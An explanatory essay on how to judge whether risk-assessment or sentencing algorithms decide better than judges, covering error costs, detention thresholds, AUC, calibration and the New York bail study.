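# When Should an Algorithm Replace a Judge? Standards for Comparing Them

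## The decisions, the algorithms and the question of replacement

Courts and parole boards in several countries use algorithms to help decide whether an accused person waits for trial in jail, how severely to punish a convicted person, and when to release a prisoner early. Most of these algorithms estimate how likely the person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. A few recommend the punishment itself. Judges have long made these decisions without such help, which raises the question of whether an algorithm would decide better and, if so, whether it should replace them. Answering these questions requires a performance standard, which is a test for whether one decision-maker's decisions are better than another's.

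In February 2020, Denis Modili pleaded guilty before a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The court's new computer system, which based its recommendations on cases from 2014 to 2019, recommended ten months in prison, but the magistrate gave him twelve. According to the entry *Malaysia* (2026) in Oxford's AI Atlas, she wanted to send a message to offenders and would-be offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time* (Ker, 2020) reports that on the same day she followed the system's recommendation of nine months for a man who had possessed 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much. The Malaysian site Gempak adds that Modili was already serving eight months for another drug offence, which may explain the difference.

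Whether ten or twelve months was the better sentence depends on the performance standard. Ten might be better if a sentence should resemble what earlier courts gave in similar cases, and twelve might be better if the extra two months would put other people off drugs. By another standard, both might be far too long for a hundredth of a gram. No later event could show which number was right. If the question had been whether Modili would turn up for his trial, the court could have released him and waited to see.

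### Bail, sentencing and parole

A bail decision comes before trial, when the law presumes the defendant innocent. The court decides whether to release the person and on what conditions. Its aims are fairly narrow. The defendant should come back to court and commit no crime in the meantime, and nobody should sit in jail without need. Many American courts have made release depend on money. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* describes how dangerous defendants who can pay go free while harmless ones who can't pay stay in jail. Even a short stay can lead to the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child, and some defendants plead guilty to crimes they may not have committed just to get out.

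Sentencing sets the punishment after a conviction. The risk of another crime is only one consideration, and people disagree about how much it should count. According to retributivist theories, punishment should fit what the offender deserves. According to consequentialist theories, the effects of punishment, such as preventing crime, justify it. The magistrate's reason for giving Modili two more months was consequentialist, but judges commonly mix the two kinds of reason and don't always say how much weight they give each.

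Parole is release from prison before the sentence ends, usually under supervision. A board normally decides whether to grant it, and its main concern, as at bail, is what the person will do once free. In Louisiana, a risk score called TIGER can by itself make a prisoner ineligible. Verite News and ProPublica (2025) reported on a prisoner whose score ruled him out partly because he had violated an earlier parole, granted after a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out past curfew.

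### What courts use in 2026

Risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date, are by far the most common kind. Nebraska Department of Correctional Services (2025) describes them as widely used across US state agencies to guide sentencing, supervision and parole. Courts use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, at the bail stage. It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent crime (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *About the Public Safety Assessment*). Its inputs are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven facts about the defendant's history with the courts. A charge already pending at the time of arrest raises all three estimates. The same organization's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as using the tool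 statewide, along with many counties, a few of which adopted it only in 2026.

COMPAS, a commercial product of Equivant, has attracted more controversy. California's corrections department has used it for at least a decade to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*.

Most of these tools are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on them and conclude that most rest on old statistical methods. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but outsiders who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. The PSA's weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers so that officials can add them easily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found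 only one machine-learning system in use that was more advanced, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that one reason is that the inputs are few and simple (age, criminal record, employment), which leaves few additional patterns for a more flexible method to detect.

A sentencing algorithm recommends or sets the punishment in an individual case, and Malaysia's system is the main working example. The judiciary built it with the company Sarawak Information Systems, and in July 2021 announced a phased extension from Sabah and Sarawak to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. In the extended version, according to Oxford's AI Atlas, a judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and in drug cases the quantity of drugs. The system compares these with past cases from Sabah and Sarawak and returns a range of sentences. Officials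 call the result a non-binding guideline, and judges treat it as one. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, in which judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could in principle read the file, apply the law and write the decision. Researchers test them in this role in experiments, but courts have so far used them to assist judges, as clerks do. The Michigan Supreme Court began using a tool called Learned Hand in 2025 when reviewing requests for permission to appeal in criminal and civil cases, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave the same tool to half a dozen civil judges to summarise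 motions and draft rulings, which the judges must review and edit before adopting.

The scope of the Los Angeles trial is a little unclear. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool only on motions judges have already decided (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026). But the contract allows tests on live cases and covers some criminal motions, including requests from convicted people to have their cases reconsidered.

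None of these courts lets a model decide a criminal case alone. Judges in England and Wales have ruled it out for now. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) commits them to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. A litigant may have trouble enforcing such a limit against an individual judge. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their official acts, covers a judge who allegedly left an order entirely to AI.

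### Counting errors

Suppose a risk assessment tool scores 1,000 people, a court releases all of them, and 300 reoffend. These numbers are invented but typical of how real tools perform.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | 180 | 210 |
| Predicted not to reoffend | 120 | 490 |

The 210 people in the top right cell are false positives, people who the tool predicted would reoffend but who did not. The 120 in the bottom left are false negatives, people who reoffended although the tool predicted they would not. The tool wrongly flags 30% of the people who do not reoffend (210 of 700) and misses 40% of those who do (120 of 300). Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here 670 of 1,000, or 67%.

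A model that ignores the files and predicts that nobody will reoffend is correct for 700 people, so its accuracy is 70%, higher than the tool's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a starker example, in which fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend and a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time. A court could do nothing with such a model, because it gives the same answer for everybody. Accuracy alone is therefore of very little use to a court, especially when the outcome is rare.

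The figures in the table also depend on a threshold. A tool of this kind produces a probability, say 35%, and somebody has to choose the level of predicted risk at which the court detains or otherwise acts. With a lower threshold, the same tool might flag 550 people instead of 390. False negatives would then fall from 120 to perhaps 75, while false positives would rise from 210 to about 325. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, which seems right because the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is.

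Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by using a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of reoffenders that a tool flags against the share of other people that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking yields 1.

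Real tools fall between the two, and nearer to guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the figures from earlier reviews:

- For six bail tools, the PSA and COMPAS among them, Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.
- For nine sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found a much wider spread, from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people it narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75.
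- An older analysis by Fazel and colleagues (2012), covering 68 studies in thirteen countries, put the average at 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool puts the pair in the wrong order three times in ten. That is clearly better than guessing, but we can't tell from the AUC whether the tool is good enough to jail people on.

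The AUC has a limitation too, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a programmer halved every probability that a tool produces, the AUC would stay the same, but a person with a true risk of 40% would now be scored at 20%. The scores would no longer be well calibrated. When a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it scores at 10% reoffend. A court that acts at a fixed threshold needs calibrated scores, because otherwise a score at the threshold may not match the risk the court has in mind. Very few validation studies report a measure of calibration.

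### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

The paper's notation helps to show why a tool's prediction and a judge's can differ. *Y* is what the person actually does, such as whether he reoffends. The tool predicts *Y* from recorded facts *X*, such as age and past convictions, so its prediction is a function *f*(*X*). A judge knows *X* and also sees unrecorded facts, *U*, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise, *ε*, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner, can also affect the judge, so the judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*).

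An AUC of 0.70 measures how well *f*(*X*) tracks *Y*, but not how well judges would predict *Y* for the same people. Judges may predict better than a respectable tool if *U* carries a lot of information, or worse than a crude one if *ε* outweighs that information.

Even if the tool predicts better than judges, those who receive its advice may decide no better than before, because they ignore it or overrule it in the cases where it was right. A tool that is worse than judges overall could still improve their decisions if it makes mistakes in different cases and the judges can tell when to follow it. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court, the PSA. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, yet their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending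 did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

Replacement raises a further difficulty because a decision involves more than a prediction. A judge who sends a low-risk murderer to prison is punishing the murder, not mispredicting the risk. At bail, where the aims are narrow, better predictions can do much to improve decisions, but at sentencing they may do little. A sentencing algorithm like the Malaysian one has no outcome *Y* at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment as their subject partly because reoffending and missed court dates provide a benchmark. There is no such benchmark for the correctness of a legal opinion or the right size of a damages award.

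### Performance and the overall verdict

How well a system does its task is only part of the case for or against using it. In *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and lawyers, Ryberg and Roberts say the possible gains from algorithmic sentencing include savings and greater consistency. The dangers they list include the repetition of historical biases, less transparent decisions and a loss of trust in the courts. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Punishment*, sets these matters aside and addresses only the question of how well a judge and an algorithm each determine the appropriate severity of sentences. It concludes that the ethics of punishment does not yet offer enough to answer even that question.

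People who run courts tend to mix arguments about the quality of decisions with arguments about efficiency. When the Chief Justice of Sabah and Sarawak defended the new system in 2020, he told reporters that it would make sentences consistent, that it saved magistrates from looking up old cases, and that Modili had been able to reconsider his plea once he knew the likely sentence. Only the first point is about the sentences themselves, and it would take a further argument to show that consistent sentences are good ones. The founder of Learned Hand argues mainly from backlogs, which is an argument about efficiency.

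Bias belongs on both sides of this division. If a tool's errors fall more heavily on one group, that is both a fault in its decisions and a reason for the public to distrust it. Cost and transparency are easier to separate from the quality of the decisions. A government might reasonably accept slightly worse decisions to clear a two-year backlog, or reject slightly better ones because nobody could explain them to the defendant. To make either choice knowingly, it would have to know how much better or worse the decisions were.

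## Why the more accurate predictor can be the worse one

Ryberg (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* that the more accurate of two predictors can be the worse one, because a prediction about reoffending can be wrong in two ways and one may do far more harm than the other. He therefore rejects the obvious standard for comparing predictors, which is how often each is right. His objection goes beyond the problem of rare outcomes, since it applies even when the judge and the algorithm both make useful predictions.

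Ryberg's analogy is testing for Covid-19. A healthy person who tests positive stays at home needlessly for a few days. An infected person who tests negative carries on as usual and passes the virus to others. Suppose one test is wrong about 4 people in 100, all of them infected, and another is wrong about 6, all of them healthy. In an epidemic the second test is better, although it is less accurate. It has a better error profile, which is how a predictor's mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives.

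If this carries over to the courts, accuracy can't be the performance standard even for risk assessment, where outcomes can at least be checked. A judge and an algorithm may be right equally often, but one may still be better because its errors do less harm.

### What an error costs

In the Covid case we know roughly what people do after a positive test, but the response to a prediction of reoffending or a missed court date depends on the court. Suppose a county uses a tool to decide which defendants get a text message reminding them of their court date. A false positive then leads to one unnecessary text. If the county uses the same scores to decide who waits for trial in jail, somebody loses weeks of freedom and perhaps a job because of a false positive. The tool makes the same mistakes in both cases. For this reason Ryberg says there is no universal answer to which error is worse.

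He describes two situations in which a less accurate algorithm would be preferable to a human. In the first, the court reacts forcefully to a prediction that someone will reoffend, and the people it wrongly releases commit only minor crimes. An algorithm with fewer false positives could then be better even if it had many more false negatives. In the second, the court reacts mildly and the crimes are serious, so an algorithm that misses fewer reoffenders could be better even if it had many more false positives.

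The harm from a false negative is hard to estimate in advance because people reoffend in different ways. If a tool predicts any new arrest, missing a defendant who shoplifts after release counts as the same error as missing one who kills. Two predictors with the same number of false negatives could therefore lead to very different amounts of harm.

A false positive at sentencing can mean extra time in prison that prevents no crime. The extra time may also be wrong because it exceeds what the offender deserves, which many theories of punishment treat as an upper limit on the sentence. Negative retributivists hold that desert sets only this limit, while limiting retributivists hold that it sets a range within which a court may consider other factors, including risk.

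Suppose the deserved range for a certain burglary is six months to a year in prison, and the court adds six months whenever the prediction is positive. A burglar who would otherwise have received six months gets a year. If the prediction was false, the extra six months serve no purpose, but his sentence is still within the deserved range. A burglar who would otherwise have received a year gets eighteen months, which is six months more than any court could justly impose on him. The second false positive is a more serious error than the first, even though both add six months.

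If eighteen months is more than the second burglar deserves, it is too much even if the prediction was right and he would have burgled again. A count of prediction errors would therefore miss part of what is wrong with the sentence. Ryberg notes that traditional positive retributivists give risk no role in setting the sentence. Measuring the injustice also requires knowing the most severe sentence an offender deserves, and theorists of desert have said little that is precise about that.

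### A judge, an algorithm and 1,000 defendants

An invented example shows how the harm from each kind of error can reverse the ranking. Of 1,000 defendants, 200 would reoffend if released. A judge and an algorithm each predict which defendants would reoffend, and the court detains everyone predicted to reoffend and releases the rest.

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 100 | 150 |
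| False negatives | 100 | 30 |
| Detained in all | 200 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |

The algorithm is more accurate, but it detains 50 more people who would have done nothing. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive and C_FN the harm from a false negative. The judge's errors cause 100 × C_FP + 100 × C_FN of harm, and the algorithm's cause 150 × C_FP + 30 × C_FN. The judge's errors cause less harm when 50 × C_FP is greater than 70 × C_FN, that is, when a false positive is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false negative.

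Someone who prefers the algorithm because it is more accurate implicitly answers this question. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it gives the same ranking as a ratio of 1. Using it as the standard implies that needlessly jailing a person is exactly as bad as failing to prevent a crime. That might be true for some crime and some length of detention, but only by coincidence.

The same costs determine the threshold that a court should use. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant would reoffend if released. If the court detains her, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it does so needlessly, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the court releases her, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

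*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With a ratio of 1.4, the threshold is 1.4 / 2.4, or about 58%. The example gives the same figure, since the algorithm detains 120 more people than the judge and prevents 70 more offences, and 70 / 120 is about 58%. If the algorithm detains everyone the judge does plus these 120, the extra detentions are worthwhile only for a court whose threshold is below 58%.

The next table gives the threshold and the weighted total of errors for four ratios, with each false negative counted as 1. The last column is for a court that releases everybody and so makes 200 false negatives.

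| C_FP / C_FN | Threshold | Judge | Algorithm | Release everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 110 | 45 | 200 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 1.4 | 58% | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| 10 | 91% | 1,100 | 1,530 | 200 |

At a ratio of 1.4, the judge does as well as the algorithm, but releasing everybody is better than either. Only half of the people the judge detains would have reoffended, and a court with a threshold of 58% should not detain a group whose average risk is 50%. At higher ratios the judge beats the algorithm, but both do more harm than good. A court that compares only the judge and the algorithm can therefore learn which is better without learning whether either is better than releasing everybody.

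Instead of going back to the judge, a court that worries about false positives can raise the algorithm's threshold. Suppose that with a higher threshold the algorithm detains only 100 people, 75 of whom would have reoffended. It then makes 25 false positives and 125 false negatives. If a false positive counts 1.4 times as much as a false negative, the weighted total is 160, lower than for any of the other options. The judge in the example has only one error profile, but the algorithm has a different one at every threshold, so it is unfair to evaluate the algorithm at a threshold that nobody with the relevant values would choose. If at some threshold it made fewer errors of both kinds than the judge, it would be preferable however the two kinds were weighted, as long as the errors within each kind were equally serious. This limits Ryberg's argument but doesn't refute it, because somebody still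 has to choose the threshold, and accuracy is the wrong guide to that choice.

### How people have set the ratio

One approach is to ask the officials who will use the forecasts, before building the tool, how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative. Richard Berk, an American statistician and criminologist, has done this when forecasting for criminal justice agencies, and he fits the model to their answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identify the Pennsylvania parole board's system, which Berk described in 2017, as a random forest. A random forest builds many decision trees from random samples of past cases and combines their predictions. A modeller can build this ratio into the forest by giving the cases of people who reoffended more weight in the samples, which makes the forest flag more people.

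If officials said that one missed violent crime was as bad as ten needless detentions, the threshold would fall to 1 / 11, or 9%. An advantage of this procedure is that officials state their values openly before anyone can adjust them to suit the results. But officials have their own interests. A parole board hears a great deal about a prisoner it released who then killed someone, but nothing about a prisoner it kept who would not have reoffended.

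For *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the law professors Stevenson and Mayson asked people how bad time in jail would be for them compared with being the victim of a crime. Stevenson recalls in *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, a UVA Law podcast interview, that the two began with their own intuitions and went back and forth until they found how much jail time seemed as bad as the crime. They then surveyed other people online. Some questions were open, such as how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a burglary. Others offered a choice, such as a month in jail or a burglary. Respondents compared the two harms directly, without putting a dollar value on either, and had to imagine themselves as both detainee and victim. Stevenson and Mayson liken this to John Rawls's idea that just principles are those a rational person would choose without knowing her own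 place in society.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers varied little with race, gender or social class. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime also gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that most respondents didn't know what they were comparing.

These figures fit a slightly different formula. The threshold above treats detaining someone who would have reoffended as harmless, but jail harms that person too. Stevenson and Mayson count the harm to everyone detained. If D is the harm of the detention and C is the harm of the crime it might prevent, detention does more good than harm only when *p* × C > D, so the threshold is D / C. (The two formulas agree if C_FN means the net loss from a wrong release, C − D.) The median respondent considered a month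 in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, so D / C is 1. A court could therefore justify a month's detention to prevent a single assault only if it were certain that the assault would otherwise happen.

No risk assessment tool comes close to meeting the survey's threshold. In a validation study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain forty of them for a month to expect to prevent one such arrest. Rearrest undercounts violent offences, since many never lead to an arrest. Even if police arrested only one violent offender in ten, the true figure would be about 25%, still far below that threshold.

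Stevenson and Mayson conclude that detention to prevent crime is almost never warranted on these terms, and that no existing tool can identify the people for whom it is. The first conclusion seems well supported for the ordinary defendant with a high score, but less clear for unusual ones. A group with an average risk of 2.5% may contain a man who has told his wife he will kill her, and a judge who has read his messages knows something the score does not reflect. Stevenson and Mayson also leave out flight risk and the wider effects of crime and jail, such as fear in a neighbourhood and the expense to the state. They expect some of these to favour detention and others release, without changing the main result.

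Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to ask when a sentence is out of proportion to the crime. Their initial results suggest that some crimes routinely bring sentences grossly disproportionate to the harm they cause. Stevenson and Mayson are encouraged by this study and others like it, which also found that many people dread confinement more than one might expect.

A German survey suggests a rather different attitude. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people about the errors of algorithms or human experts in several fields. For predictions of reoffending, respondents stated the maximum false positive and false negative rates they would accept. When an algorithm made the predictions, they found false negatives less acceptable than false positives, though the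 difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the answers.

The question did not require respondents to trade one error against the other, and most seem to have wished for a better predictor. They wanted 18 percentage points fewer false positives than they believed algorithms made, and 21 points fewer false negatives. With an actual reoffending rate of about 31%, an algorithm could meet their standards only if about 91% of the people it flagged as future reoffenders did reoffend. For the algorithm in the example above, that share is 53%.

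Asking people for acceptable error rates can also hide how many false positives they are accepting for each false negative. Where 31% of people reoffend, a predictor with the same error rate for reoffenders and non-reoffenders makes more than two false positives for each false negative. A respondent who thinks equal rates are fair has accepted that ratio, perhaps without noticing.

### Whose valuation should count

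The people a prediction affects want different things from it. Rebitschek and colleagues point out that an offender who will reoffend gains from a false negative, while one who won't wants to avoid a false positive. Potential victims want to be sure that the people a court releases are safe. The German public's preferences overlapped with those of potential victims and of offenders who won't reoffend, but not with those of future reoffenders. Their suffering in jail might count, though few people would think their wish to escape detection should.

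Stevenson and Mayson base their own answer, for detention before trial, on American law. Courts allow such detention when the public interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but they forbid punishment before conviction. Stevenson and Mayson infer that a court may not discount the harm to a defendant on the ground that he is probably guilty. Yet when they wrote, almost 500,000 people in the United States were in jail awaiting trial on any given day, and they suspect that the system discounts this harm heavily.

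A court might jail people with a 2.5% risk of a violent offence for a month. If that month is as bad for each of them as an assault would be for the victim, the decision makes sense as prevention only if the detainee's suffering counts for at most a fortieth of the victim's. Some courts have other reasons to detain, and many defendants are in jail only because they can't pay bail. But a court that detains people only because of the danger they pose would need to defend a weighting of roughly one fortieth.

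One could object that the survey asked the wrong question. I may think a week in jail is worse than a robbery and still believe that, when someone must bear a risk, it should be the person who creates it. Stevenson and Mayson concede that it can seem unjust not to discount the welfare of a defendant credibly accused of threatening someone, but they reply that the presumption of innocence rules this out. That reply is strong at bail but weaker at sentencing, where the court has established guilt and the defendant may deserve some of the suffering. The right ratio for bail could therefore be wrong for sentencing, even with the same tool and the same crimes.

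An elected legislature is probably the best body to set the ratio, since it answers to both people who fear crime and people who might be jailed. It may still undervalue detainees, who are disproportionately poor and have little influence. A survey that asks respondents to imagine both positions could partly correct for this. But it would only measure how bad each position is for the person in it, so a legislature would still have to decide how far a defendant's conduct can reduce his claim.

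### Leaving the values to the court

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developers of risk tools can't stay out of this dispute, because designing a tool requires trade-offs that reflect values. He draws on the philosophy of inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of the argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

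Like the scientist, a developer who labels a defendant "high risk" has had to decide how much evidence justifies the label, because the data never establish that this person will reoffend. The data can't determine the right threshold either, and a developer who worries mainly about victims will set it lower than one who worries mainly about needless detention.

Perhaps the developer shouldn't use labels. The tool can report that defendants like this one reoffend 35% of the time, and the court can decide whether that is enough to detain them. The formula for the threshold seems to support this division, since *p* is on one side and the costs are on the other. A judge could release a shoplifter with a 35% risk and detain a man accused of attempted murder with the same risk.

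Much of this reply is right. People with very different values can use the same calibrated probability, whereas a label is useful only to those who share the values of whoever set the threshold. Moving the decision from a company to a court also gives it to someone who has legal authority and must answer for it. But courts often receive a category or a recommendation with a threshold already built in, and a tool that reports its results this way does not leave the values to the court at all.

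But even a tool that reports only probabilities reflects choices about errors. Its developer must choose whether to predict any arrest or only arrests for violence, and whether to count the next six months or the next three years. Each choice changes which defendants score 35%. The developer must also decide whether 300 past cases from another county are enough to support the estimate, or whether to tell the court that the risk is unknown. Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, again on evidence that falls short of proof.

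How much these choices matter varies and has to be established empirically. If two reasonable developers would give a defendant 34% and 36%, the values in the design hardly affect him, but if they would give him 15% and 40%, a court that follows either number is unknowingly adopting that developer's judgement. Biddle's example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of a proprietary prediction tool at sentencing. When the design is secret, a judge may be unable to tell whether another reasonable developer's tool would have given a very different number.

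The reply also leaves each judge to choose a ratio. One judge may detain at 9% and another at 58%, so two defendants with identical scores could fare differently depending on who heard their cases. A legislature could prevent this by fixing one threshold for everyone, but it would then have to make a single value judgement for all cases.

Probabilities alone can't settle whether the algorithm should replace the judge. Judges rarely write down a percentage. The records contain their decisions to release or detain, so a researcher needs a threshold to turn the tool's probabilities into decisions before she can compare the two. Using the AUC doesn't remove the need for a threshold, because a tool with a higher AUC can still make worse errors at the threshold where a particular court decides.

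## Testing algorithms against judges in bail cases

Bail cases offer the best chance of a purely factual comparison between an algorithm and a judge, because the law ties the decision to a prediction. The main studies use New York City records from 2008 to 2013, when state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. Most other American jurisdictions also had judges consider the risk of a new crime. Guilt and deserved punishment were supposed to play no part. If an algorithm predicts better than a judge under such a law, it should also decide better, once somebody has decided how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

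Court records show judges' decisions but not the predictions behind them, and they include outcomes for only some defendants. To conclude anything about judges from these records, a researcher must make assumptions about what the recorded outcome measures, what detained defendants would have done if released, and what the judges were trying to achieve.

### What the comparison assumes

A court wants to know whether a released defendant will commit a crime, but the records usually show only whether the police arrested him again, so rearrest serves as a proxy for crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with local conditions such as police resources.

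If 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 15% and 7.5%. An algorithm trained on these arrests will score people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a later check against arrests will seem to confirm the scores. A judge who treated the two groups alike would be right that they reoffend at the same rate, but would look like the worse predictor. Using arrests to measure reoffending therefore favours the algorithm, because it learned to predict arrests while the judge may have been trying to predict crimes.

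*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats this as a problem of validity, the social science term for whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. It proposes questions about the task and the data for developers to answer when deciding whether to build a tool at all.

Missed court dates are a better outcome to study, because the court records them itself and policing has little effect on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use them. But missed dates are still only a proxy for flight, since a defendant who overslept and one who left the country both count as failing to appear.

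Even with a perfect measure, many outcomes would be missing. If a court detains a defendant, it never learns whether he would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). The simplest remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. That works only if judges had no other useful information when they chose whom to detain.

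Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, illustrate the danger with gang tattoos, which judges can see but the records don't mention. In an invented example, judges hear the cases of 100 young defendants with similar records. They detain the 20 with tattoos and release the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. A researcher who doesn't know about the tattoos will assume that 10% of the detained group, or 2 people, would also have missed court. If the true figure is 60%, 12 of them would have. An algorithm that released all 100 would then appear to cause 10 missed court dates when it would really cause 20.

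The remaining assumption is that judges care only about the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may release a risky defendant because she underestimated the risk, or because she knew the risk but thought that in jail he would lose his job and his children would be left without a parent. She may also care more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing ever more Black defendants. An algorithm's decisions could lead to fewer missed court dates than hers but be worse on everything else she cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues call the error of ignoring these other aims omitted payoff bias, and they chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges few aims to consider.

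### The New York study

Kleinberg and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and economists, had records of 758,027 New York City defendants. Judges had to decide whether to release each one. They released 73.6%, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. For convenience, the paper calls a missed court date a "crime" when discussing New York, so its widely cited reductions in crime are mainly reductions in missed court dates.

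The model uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race or ethnicity. The team trained the model on one part of the data and tested it on another. Its AUC was 0.707, about the same as that of the tools courts already use.

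Even with an ordinary AUC, an algorithm can be useful if it ranks defendants by risk better than judges do. The two rankings differed most for the riskiest people. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the algorithm ranked riskiest, for whom it predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, so the judges had not picked out a safe minority whom the algorithm had misjudged. But they might have known the risk and accepted it because they thought detention was very harmful.

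The study compared lenient judges with strict ones to tell whether judges released risky defendants because they mispredicted risk or because they had a high threshold for detention. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse at about the same time see similar defendants on average. The team sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had agreed with the algorithm about who was risky and only had a lower threshold for detention, all of their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including people with a low predicted risk.

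This test needs no guesses about detained defendants because it starts with people whom the most lenient judges released, and their outcomes are known. It then estimates what would have happened if the court had detained some of them. The second most lenient group of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have cut them by 20.1%. The algorithm could have matched the judges' 9.9% by detaining only 2.8 points more. On average across the four stricter groups, it needed about half as many extra detentions as the judges for the same reduction.

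Kleinberg and colleagues found that people released by lenient judges behaved almost the same as people with similar records released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting dangerous people by signs missing from the records, the people they released should have behaved better. The algorithm would then have been starting from a group these judges had already screened, and they would deserve the credit for its results.

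### How large the gains might be

The study also simulated a court in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and makes every decision. This court would release some people whom the judges had detained, so the selective labels problem returns. The main estimate assumes that those people would have behaved like similar people whom judges released. The worst case assumes that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have detained would have missed court, which is as unfavourable to the algorithm as the evidence allows. The table gives the results. Its worst-case figures are calculated from the share of the main gains that the study reports would remain.

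| Simulation | Fewer missed court dates, same number detained | Fewer people detained, same number of missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| New York, main estimate | 24.7% | 42% |
| New York, worst case | about 14% | about 19% |
| 40 large urban counties | 18.8% (missed court dates or rearrests) | 24.5% (same missed court dates or rearrests) |

The gains are substantial even in the worst case, which is very pessimistic. One reason is that most of the improvement comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and the outcomes for those people are on record. The results for the urban counties come from 151,461 felony defendants between 1990 and 2009. They are weaker evidence because the data don't identify the judges, so lenient and strict judges can't be compared.

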